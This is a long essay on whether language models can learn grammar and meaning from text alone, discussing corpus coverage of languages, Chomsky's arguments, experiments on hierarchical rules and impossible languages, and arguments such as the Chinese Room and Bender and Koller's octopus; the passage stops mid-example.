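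English dominates the web, although its share depends on what one counts. It is the main language of 40.6% of the pages in a July 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive supplies much of the text in training corpora, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports 45.1% for English and 5.2% for Chinese, using the language tags in Common Crawl's text files. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026. These figures don't measure English's share of the tokens in any particular model's training, since developers filter and reweight web text. Web text in other languages is also unevenly distributed, with ten languages accounting for about three quarters of the documents in FineWeb-2,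 a web corpus without English, based on figures in *Apertus* (2025).

Models tend to perform worse in languages with fewer resources. Massoud and Ahmadi ranked languages by their resources and by how well models handled them, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Translation performance across 807 languages had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of corpora, and reading comprehension across 112 languages had a correlation of 0.69 with the amount of translated text. These correlations don't measure how much performance drops as resources shrink. Most of the languages with the least text have no tests, and the broadest tests also draw on the Bible. Some low scores are due to labelling. For example, Malay, with about 250 million speakers, scores only 24 out of 100 on the index, largely because researchers label most of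 the relevant data as Indonesian.

Most languages have no established written form, so a text corpus cannot include them. Others have a written form that varies from writer to writer. *Oral to Web* (2026) reports that many minority languages of Bangladesh lack a standard spelling, which makes methods designed for text hard to apply. Recordings are an alternative, but they are also scarce. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) lists a 61-hour speech corpus for Fongbe, a West African language. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) used a total of 82 hours of training audio for 50 of the least-resourced languages in its main experiments, or less than two hours per language on average. By comparison, OpenAI trained its speech recognition system Whisper on 680,000 hours.

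Signed languages lose even more in writing, because none has a written form in wide everyday use. Researchers often transcribe them as glosses, which label each sign with a word from a spoken language, but a simple gloss leaves out much of the grammar. In American Sign Language, raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, and a signer can assign a person to a point in space and later refer to them by pointing there. Deaf people usually write in the surrounding spoken language, so their text adds to the corpus of English or Bengali, not of their own language.

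### Whether incomplete data can be enough

Birhane and McGann reject data completeness for two reasons. First, some of what people do with language leaves no trace in text, like Dana's glance and the name she avoided. Second, a corpus "freezes" people's activity "in time", while the people themselves carry on talking. Like models, people learn from what others say, but they add to it as they learn, whereas a model trains on a fixed body of practice.

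They are clearly right about what text directly records, but readers may be able to infer what it leaves out. For example, if the transcript continues "It was her brother", a reader can tell that Dana stressed "she". But context does not always help this much. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave text models up to three preceding sentences, accuracy on emphasis changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

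Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, give a more general reason why text might be enough. They regard a vocabulary as a store of useful distinctions that a community has built up over generations. Few people, if any, could invent number words, yet children learn them with the rest of the language. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that counts. Language is therefore a compressed model of the world as people experience it. A network that becomes good enough at predicting text will recover much of this model, including causal relations and perceptual ones, such as which colours look alike.

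Lupyan and colleagues draw part of their evidence from deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language, and who have difficulty with some tasks that involve spatial reasoning or other people's beliefs. Mahowald and colleagues stress that language and thought rely on separate areas of the brain. Lupyan and colleagues answer that this specialisation may develop with practice, and that language can still shape thinking elsewhere in the brain. For machines, the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds, but they do not carry out the comparison. They also note that models see far more language than any person does, which affects what models can show about how children learn grammar.

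Compression also makes text incomplete, because people leave out what they expect others to know. Few writers mention that bananas are yellow or that a dropped cup falls. Human readers can supply these facts from experience, while a model has to learn them from text that states them. A very large corpus contains many such statements about bananas, but few or none about what Tom and Dana know about each other.

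Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) argue in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* that text carries a great deal, because meaning arises from how people use words and a corpus records part of that use. A model of the patterns in a corpus will therefore capture some meaning, though in a limited and distorted way. On this basis they reject the strict division between form and meaning that is central to the dispute over whether a model could learn meaning from text alone. They compare a language to a glove shaped by the movements of a hand. A speaker puts a living hand in the glove, while a language model moves it electronically with nothing inside. Readers see the familiar movements, fill in the missing context and assume that there is a hand.

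One example comes from a survey about the Covid pandemic, which asked people whether they had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. Given the same question, GPT-3 wrote that it had felt more anxious and had been having "more intrusive thoughts about the virus". The answer could pass for a participant's, although GPT-3 had not lived through a pandemic. It could produce the answer from patterns in what many people had written about anxiety and illness.

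This shows that a system can describe an experience convincingly without having had it. The example is less relevant to abilities such as counting. A system that gives the right total for any new collection of objects can count, at least in the ordinary practical sense, whereas someone who says they are anxious may not be. So the patterns in text may be enough for number, where Lupyan and colleagues have a strong case, but not for the feelings and purposes that Durt and colleagues have in mind.

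### Training on more than text

Many models now also learn from sources that fill different gaps: sound, images, text written by other models, and the results of their own attempts at tasks.

Audio restores stress, tone and timing, but a model may fail to use them when it answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested Qwen2-Audio, a speech and text model from 2024. A small classifier identified the right level of emphasis for 84.2% of words from the activity of the model's audio component, nearly as good as the best speech model. When they gave the chat version a recording and asked it directly, it scored 39.2%, which is worse than always guessing the lowest level. It often repeated the words without labelling them, so part of the problem may have been the unusual task. Still, adding sound to the data does not guarantee that the assistant will distinguish "I never said *she* took it" from "I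 never said she *took* it".

Images can supply some of what writers don't bother to mention, such as the colour of a banana. Video can show gestures, faces and signing, so it could in principle record a signed language much more fully than any gloss. But the video has to exist, and someone usually has to translate or label it before a model can link it to other languages. A film of Dana's office would still be a fixed record, showing her glance at the door but not why she looked.

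Synthetic text, written by a model for training, can turn scarce material into a larger and more varied supply of exercises. *Kakugo* (2026) used a teacher model to write training data for 54 languages with few resources, then trained small models on the results. For 40 of those languages, the researchers required at least 50,000 documents in FineWeb-2, because they did not expect the teacher to write reliably in languages with fewer. Synthetic text can therefore help with a language that a strong model already handles fairly well, but it can't show how people speak an unrecorded language. It can also carry over traces of another language, as the translated instructions for Italian models did.

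Rewards for checked results add information that no recorded text contained. The model's own attempts produce the data, so this part of its training is not a fixed record of what other people did. That answers part of Birhane and McGann's objection. But a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and only about an outcome that somebody decided to check. A reward for working code gives no information about why Dana lowered her voice. Human ratings come closer to providing that kind of information because they record how people react to a reply, though the rater is often not the person who needed the reply.

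| What text leaves out | What can supply it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, tone and timing | Audio | Reliable use of them in the model's answers |
| Gesture, facial expression and signing | Video | Enough recordings, with translations or labels |
| How familiar things look | Images | Touch, taste and effort |
| Languages with little or no writing | New recordings of their speakers or signers | Most of those recordings |
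| Whether an action works | Rewards and tool results | Outcomes that nobody checks |
| Purposes, shared history and what was left unsaid | Inference from context | Whatever the context does not reveal |

People can also face the gap in the last row. A colleague at the next desk could hear everything Dana says, including the stress and the pause, and still not know whom she suspects. Tom may not know either, but he can ask her. Even a perfect recording would leave a model in the colleague's position, because only someone taking part in the conversation can ask Dana what she meant.

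## What grammar a model can learn from strings of words

A transcript of a conversation preserves grammar better than it preserves tone of voice or the speakers' shared history. It keeps the word order, most word endings and small words such as "that". Of the four senses of understanding, command of grammar is therefore the one a model trained on text is most likely to achieve. Yet for decades many linguists held that even grammar could not be learned from statistics about words.

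### Two arguments from Chomsky

In 1957 Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers can tell that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither had ever occurred in English and concluded that any statistical model would reject both on the same grounds.

The argument works well against models that count word sequences. The simplest of these estimates the probability of a word from the one before it:

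P(ideas | green) = count of "green ideas" / count of "green"

If "green ideas" never occurs in the corpus, the estimate is zero, and so is the probability of the whole sentence. The scrambled version also gets zero. Counting models also use only a few words at a time. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", so a model limited to fewer than five words cannot determine whether "are" or "is" is correct.

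Neural networks can use words from much further back, and they can treat "green ideas" as similar to adjectives and nouns that did occur together. But probability is still a poor measure of grammar, as Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the grammar being tested, such as "are" or "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". GPT-2 gives the correct verb the higher probability in nearly all such pairs, while people produce the correct verb about 85% of the time.

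Chomsky's other argument, from the "poverty of the stimulus", is about children. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. A child learning a language has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is limited and often ambiguous, and leaves most of the wrong rules standing.
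3. Children reliably settle on the right rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learning method could do this.
5. Children must therefore have innate biases that are specific to language.

Language models are relevant to the inference from step 4 to step 5. If a network with no such biases learns the right rule from similar input, it is no longer hard to see how a general-purpose learner could learn it.

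The classic example is the yes-or-no question. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" when the auxiliary, or helping verb, moves to the front. Two rules would produce this result. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, show how they come apart in "My walrus that will eat can giggle":

| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Linear: move the first auxiliary | Will my walrus that eat can giggle? |
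| Hierarchical: move the main verb's auxiliary | Can my walrus that will eat giggle? |

The linear rule needs only the order of the words. The hierarchical rule treats "my walrus that will eat" as a single unit, with "will" inside it and "can" outside. Children follow the hierarchical rule consistently from about age four and a half. Yet sentences that would show which rule is correct make up less than 0.1% of what they hear by one count and 0.22% by another.

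### Learning from strings, representing more than strings

Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that publishes commentaries alongside its main articles. They argue that language models learn real linguistic structure and that linguists should study them without giving up linguistic theory. Their reply to the commentators, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), traces many of the objections to an argument that they call the String Statistics Strawman:

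1. Language is a formal system that generates grammatical sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like the old counting models, are statistical models that learn from strings of words.
3. Chomsky established in 1957 that the statistics of strings cannot characterise such a system.
4. Language models therefore do not model language in this sense.

Futrell and Mahowald can accept that language is richly structured and that models train on strings. They deny that models can therefore represent only patterns in strings, because a learner's representations can be richer than its input. Children hear a stream of sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only patterns of sound. The failures of 1957 also involved a particular kind of model. Futrell and Mahowald say that using them to set limits for today's networks is like using the Wright brothers' first flights to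 prove that jets can't cross the Atlantic.

Working with probabilities doesn't rule out hierarchy either. A probabilistic grammar gives each rule a probability. For example, one rule might build a plain noun phrase ("my walrus") with probability 0.8, and another might add a clause to it ("my walrus that will eat") with probability 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities of the rules used to build a sentence gives the probability of building it that way. So a grammar that builds sentences entirely from phrases within phrases can assign probabilities to strings, as a language model does.

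This only partly answers Bolhuis and colleagues, who contrast the "probabilistic nature" of the models with the recursive system in the human mind. They could still be right that no actual model builds such structures, which is a question for experiments.

### Teaching networks to ask questions

McCoy and colleagues built a miniature English of 66 words and trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads one word at a time, on 120,000 of its sentences. The networks had to copy some statements and turn others into questions. They copied statements like the one about the walrus that will eat, but never saw the corresponding questions, so their training data fitted both rules. The researchers trained 1,200 networks in all, with 100 random starting points for each combination of six network designs and two versions of the language. They then tested which auxiliary each network put first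 when turning the withheld kind of statement into a question.

Only one of the six designs strongly favored moving the main verb's auxiliary, and several others nearly always moved the first auxiliary. All six did better in the version of the language where verbs agreed with their subjects, probably because agreement gives further clues to sentence structure. Children learning English often repeat an auxiliary, as in "Could his newt who can giggle could swim?" Networks of the successful design did this too, but they also produced "Could his newt who giggle could swim?", an error that no child made in a well-known study.

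Futrell and Mahowald cite this experiment as a case of networks learning the linear rule, which fits most of the designs but not the successful one. They contrast it with Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), who in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's large models. What mattered was which tokens a network had to predict. Suppose that a statement of 10 tokens, a marker asking for a question and a question of 10 tokens make 21 tokens in all. Language modelling adds up the loss over the whole sequence:

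loss = −Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens), for i = 1 to 21

McCoy and colleagues' method starts the sum at token 12, so only the question counts. Ahuja and colleagues compared five such training objectives on five tasks, and only language modelling did well on all of them. On English questions, it averaged about 75% over five runs, with some runs reaching 100%. A network that followed the linear rule would have scored 0%. Ahuja and colleagues used data from a later experiment by McCoy's group, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. Still, when they trained a recurrent network on that data, it too followed the hierarchical rule with language modelling but not with McCoy's method.

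They explain this by simplicity, using Bayes' rule:

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

Simpler grammars have a higher P(grammar). The rule "move the first auxiliary" is simple if the learner only has to move auxiliaries. A learner that has to predict every word also needs rules for the statements, and a grammar that reuses the same rules for noun phrases wherever they occur can then be simpler overall. On a related task about verb agreement, the transformers generalised hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored better on this measure, but not in a case where it didn't.

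The researchers also looked inside a network partway through training, when it was scoring 30%. They switched off different sets of components and isolated two parts, one that followed the hierarchical rule perfectly and one that followed the linear rule. Both parts persisted as training continued, even though the whole network's behaviour moved towards the hierarchical rule. A network can therefore contain both the right rule and a misleading shortcut. When the training data included 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, the part that followed the linear rule never formed.

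These experiments show that a network can learn a hierarchical rule without having one built in. But they used sentences from a tidy artificial grammar, not the real speech that children learn from.

### Explicit judgements and everyday use

Large models have learned from real text, and their English is almost always grammatical. Murphy and colleagues, quoted by Futrell and Mahowald, say this is not enough because the models "do not infer grammar the way humans do". In one of their tests, "glart" is both a noun for an alien creature and a verb meaning "to please", and the model has to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Because the word is invented, the model can't rely on how often people use it. But Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure of the answer themselves. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the intended answer and added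 that this could change if "glart" took its subject and object in a different arrangement from "please".

In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Gary Lupyan (2025) objects to tests of this kind altogether. He points out that a five-year-old can speak very well without being able to diagram a sentence or explain what makes it ungrammatical. "What counts is use!" he writes. In Lupyan's account, judging grammaticality explicitly is a separate skill that models acquire later. After pre-training alone, a model gives ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities but can't answer questions about grammaticality. It seems to gain that ability from a little further training on instructions, even when none of them mentions grammaticality.

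Lupyan's idea of use also includes working out what people think and persuading them to do things, which takes much more than grammar. Fluent use is good evidence that a model has learned grammar, but only the grammar of that language. Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson (2026), in *Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English*, report a test of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model, from 2024, was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Icelandic children seem to master this pattern from 20 million words or fewer, while the largest online corpus of Icelandic has about 2.6 billion. Newer models may well have caught up, but tests in English would not have revealed the problem.

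### Possible and impossible languages

Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT and similar programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If a program can learn any pattern, its mastery of English would tell us little about human language. Bolhuis and colleagues agree, and add that children cannot acquire rules based purely on linear order.

*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell, Mahowald et al., 2024) tested the charge. The researchers altered English text in ways that no human language would allow, and trained a small GPT-2 network from scratch five times on each version. In one version, the marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural comes four words after the verb, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". They measured learning by perplexity, exp(average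 loss per token). A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The networks reached low perplexity sooner on ordinary English. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by fixed shuffles, which rearrange the words of all sentences of the same length in the same arbitrary way. So "with equal facility" is false as a universal claim.

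Bowers and Mitchell (2026), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think this misses Chomsky's point. They argue that a random shuffle has no structure to learn, and that a fixed shuffle amounts to a different language for each sentence length, which any learner would find hard. The other altered versions were nearly as easy as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder to some degree. Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the design to eight more languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and concluded that the networks fail to separate possible languages from impossible ones.

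Size also matters. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much higher a model's perplexity was on an altered version than on comparable English:

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |
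| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |

The gap shrinks as models grow, except for random shuffles. However, the larger models had already learned ordinary language before they were given the altered versions, so they may have been learning to decode the altered text back into English. The results show that large models can learn unnatural patterns, but not how easily they would learn them from scratch.

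Futrell and Mahowald suggest that models have a bias towards "information locality", meaning they learn best when words that help predict each other are close together. This would explain much of the pattern. Reversing a whole sentence leaves the distance between any two words unchanged, and it raised GPT-2's perplexity by only about 1%. Shuffling scatters related words and raised perplexity most. Human languages also tend to keep related words together, so the bias helps models learn them. But Chomsky attributes a different bias to children, one that concerns hierarchy. The networks still learned quite well when part of a sentence was reversed, even though this cuts across its phrases.

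Another objection concerns what counts as a bias. Futrell and Mahowald report Rawski and Heinz's argument that every learner has hard limits, since it can only consider hypotheses it can compute. They reply that this is true of every possible learner, so it doesn't distinguish one from another. The objection is still a useful warning to enthusiasts, because a network's success can't show that grammar is learnable without any biases. At most, it shows that the biases need not be specific to grammar.

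The comparison also lacks good human data, because researchers can't raise a child on an impossible language such as backwards English. Both sides cite the same brain-imaging study, in which adults learned invented rules based on real languages and on impossible variants. Bolhuis and colleagues stress that a network involving Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules, while Futrell and Mahowald stress that people learned the impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

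### How much text it takes

The amount of data is a more serious problem for the comparison with children:

| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child by age five | 6 to 60 million words, depending on the estimate |
| BabyLM, smaller track | Up to 10 million words |
| BabyLM, larger track | Up to 100 million words |
| GPT-3 | About 300 billion tokens |
| Recent large models | Trillions or tens of trillions of tokens |

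GPT-3's corpus was about 5,000 times as large as even the highest estimate for children. In the BabyLM challenge, which started in 2023, researchers try to train the best model they can within the limits in the table. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the 2026 edition keeps both limits and adds a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares scores on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs that covers 12 areas of English grammar. The best model, which learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. A GPT-2 network, which only predicts the next word, scored 75% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their combined judgements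 score 96%.

The models also have some advantages over children. They can train on the text up to ten times, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit computing power. Only about 10% of the best model's training text was speech addressed to children, and much of the rest was educational writing.

BLiMP mostly tests common constructions, while the poverty of the stimulus argument is about rare ones. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on text that resembles a child's input, about three quarters of it transcribed speech in the smaller corpora, and tested them on four constructions from that debate. A score of 50% would be chance:

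| Good and bad example | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68% | 76% | 82% |
| When do you wanna laugh? / Who do you wanna laugh? | 65% | 75% | 92% |
| The boy said the girl likes herself. / The boy said the girl likes himself. | 53% | 62% | 73% |
| Will the man who did read the book leave? / Did the man who read the book will leave? | 55% | 54% | 52% |

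Most of these scores improve with more text, but the score in the last row, the walrus problem again, stays near chance. Children master all four constructions by about age six. The researchers removed every sentence that directly illustrated the question or reflexive rules from some of the corpora. This made no consistent difference, so the networks learned what they did from indirect evidence. Adding biases that might help, such as early training on nested brackets, improved the networks' grammar in general but did not reliably help with these four constructions.

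Yang and colleagues conclude that such generalisations could arise without innate syntax, but that learning them as efficiently as a child does requires biases they have not yet found. Bazin and colleagues put more weight on the failures, and argue that BabyLM has neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument nor shown that an innate grammar is necessary. The two positions are compatible. No network in either review has reliably learned the hierarchical rule for questions, the construction at the centre of the debate, from as many words of text as a child hears.

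With far more text, the problem largely disappears. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79% on questions, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of sentence in the test. GPT-5.4's training data presumably also included linguists' discussions of these constructions, which no child has read.

### Command of grammar, and how people acquire it

Large models have a command of English grammar by any reasonable practical standard. They write fluently and distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even in rare constructions. They may not have the same command of languages with much less text. A model that has this command of a language's grammar understands the language in the first of the four senses.

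This success counts against the claim that no learner could acquire such a grammar without innate knowledge of language. In *Mutually assured disruption*, Ambridge (2026) goes further and calls the models an "existence proof" that grammar doesn't require abstract rules and categories. The networks do start without these, but it is less clear that they still lack them after training, since Ahuja and colleagues found something very like a hierarchical rule in their trained networks.

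A model can show that something is possible without showing how it actually happens. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* illustrates this with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of agents on a grid and had them move if too few of their neighbours, say under a third, were of their own kind. The grid became segregated, so strong prejudice isn't necessary for segregation. But this does not show how any real city became segregated, or that prejudice played no part. Similarly, children could have an innate preference for hierarchical rules even if a network can learn such rules without one, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledged in 2018. If so, the grammar in a speaker's mind, Chomsky's I-language, might still depend heavily on that preference.

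Children also learn some things in an order that frequency does not predict. *No usage-based linguistics without language use* (Bunzeck, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared Finnish and Polish children with a computational model of learning verb endings. The children heard the "you" forms of verbs very often, and the model, given similar input, produced them well before the "I" forms. But the children used the "I" forms earlier and more accurately, perhaps because they had things to say about themselves.

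## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

A corpus shows how people arrange words, such as "coconut" appearing near "palm" and "milk", but it does not show the things those words refer to. People were asking whether a machine could learn meaning from such arrangements long before large language models existed, and two of the best-known sceptical arguments date from 1980 and 1990.

### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

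The philosopher John Searle wrote *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) in response to programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although they aren't told this, and the programs could give similar answers.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands out "answers". The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concludes that a computer running these rules as a program doesn't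 understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

Some critics reply that the man is part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. This answer works only if a person must understand whatever a system inside them understands, which the critics deny.

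Searle's conclusion applies to programs regardless of the data that went into them. If he is right, a model also trained on camera images would understand no more than one trained only on text, so his argument can't identify a problem specific to text.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads only to more Chinese. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from a connection to the world. Otherwise, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) puts it, their meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like the meaning of the words in a book.

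According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, Harnad was thinking of systems built from hand-written symbols and rules, and hoped to solve the problem by combining these systems with neural networks. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the problem to text as well, on the grounds that words on a page are just more symbols. But a corpus gives a learner more information than a dictionary does, because it records what people chose to say, in what order and how often, and those choices depend on what they meant.

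### The octopus

The most influential argument about language models in particular comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. M pairs each expression with the intents it can evoke, so "Open the window!" is paired with wanting a window open. Understanding is working out the intent from the expression. Listeners use both the expression's conventional meaning, the part that stays the same in every use, and the situation. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you have to work out from the situation that you should put your hand inside your coat.

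In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it has noticed that these words occur in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail". It has also noticed that B often greeted such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. The reply satisfies A only because A supplies the meaning. Later, an angry bear chases A, who picks up some sticks and asks for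 help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what A means, and A would notice the deception unless the bear killed A first.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants do much better, having trained on a great deal of text about bears. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Bender and Koller answer in advance that the amount of text is irrelevant, since none of it contains the intents. How far that answer goes depends on which of several conclusions they want to draw:

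| Conclusion | What it needs besides the definition of meaning |
|---|---|
| Text does not contain the meaning relation | Nothing, since text has only one half of each pair |
| Nobody could work out the relation from text | Text must leave too many possibilities open |
| A learner without the relation will eventually give itself away | It must be unable to generalise well enough from form |
| Today's assistants do not understand | Images, ratings and tool results must not supply what is missing |

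The definition therefore guarantees only that the data don't contain the intents, and learners often infer things their data don't contain. For example, strings of words don't contain nested phrases, yet the small transformers that Ahuja and colleagues trained learned a rule that depends on nesting.

Bender and Koller support the stronger conclusions with evidence about children. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. Toddlers learn a new word from someone who is paying attention to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. This shows what children need, but networks may need something different, as the evidence on grammar suggests. As for today's assistants, Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some aspects of meaning from text combined with other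 data.

They also propose two tests. One is to train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then ask it to run a program. The other is to give a model English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and then ask how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that the tests are ridiculous, because the training data lack what the model would need. Later researchers found that the missing links might be at least partly recoverable in both cases.

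### Learning from statements of equality

Programmers write checks into their code. After setting x to 3, a programmer may add the line "assert x == 3", which stops the program if x has any other value. Programmers expect their checks to pass, so the code contains evidence about the values of its expressions. Bender and Koller accept this but say that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret such checks.

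Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from this evidence under ideal conditions. Their learner can consult an oracle, an imaginary source of correct answers, about any two expressions e and e′ in any context κ:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

The learner has to give every expression a representation after asking the oracle a finite number of questions. It succeeds if another program, which can't consult the oracle, can always tell whether two expressions are equal in a context, given only their representations and the context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the language's semantics.

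They prove that a learner can do this whenever each expression has the same value everywhere, as in arithmetic, where 2+6 is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. To represent "2+2", it checks each string with the oracle until it finds one with the same value, which is "4", and stores that string's position in the list. It stores the same number for "1+3". The search always finishes, because the expression itself is on the list. The learner can then identify exactly which expressions are equal without ever having counted anything.

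In most languages, however, values depend on context. "It" can refer to different things in English, and the same variable can have different values in Python. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of tiny languages, based on Python, in which this defeats the learner. Each language has a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program states a number n and contains an expression, leq(), that is True if n is less than M and False otherwise. The proof that no learner can emulate the whole family runs as follows:

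1. Suppose that M is infinite. Whenever the learner asks whether leq() equals True, the answer is yes.
2. The learner has to stop at some point. Say that the largest n it has asked about is 1,000.
3. If M had been 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and stored the same representations.
4. But when n is 1,001, leq() is True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001.
5. The same representations can't be right for both languages, so the learner fails in at least one of them.

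Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result is likely. Their standard is very strict, since one mistake about one enormous number counts as failure. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can learn all it needs in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The same difficulty would also face someone who ran the programs and watched the output, because after seeing "True" a thousand times they still couldn't rule out that M is 1,001. The theorem is therefore more about the limits of finite evidence than about the lack of contact with the world.

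### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "John has a cat" entails "John has a pet". Correct inference, the second of the four senses of understanding, consists largely of recognising entailment. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that a learner could in principle recover entailment from the probabilities of texts, if their writers were cooperative in a particular way.

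The philosopher Paul Grice held that people try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. The proof turns this into a formula. A speaker who believes w, and who has just said x, says y with a probability that depends on how much y would tell the listener and how much effort it takes:

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α × information − cost)

The number α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. If all texts come from such speakers, then x entails y exactly when

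p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here $ marks the end of a text. The left side compares saying y after x with stopping after x, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. Repeating y tells the listener nothing new, so the two sides are equal if saying y after x is just as redundant.

For a small example, suppose that John may have a cat, a dog, both or neither, and that all four are equally likely. Speakers can say that he has a cat, a dog or a pet, or they can stop. Let the cost of each sentence halve its weight, let stopping be free, and set α to 3. After "John has a cat", the speaker weighs the options like this:

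| What comes next | Weight if he has only a cat | Weight if he has both |
|---|---|---|
| "John has a cat" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "John has a pet" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "John has a dog" | 0 | 4 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 |

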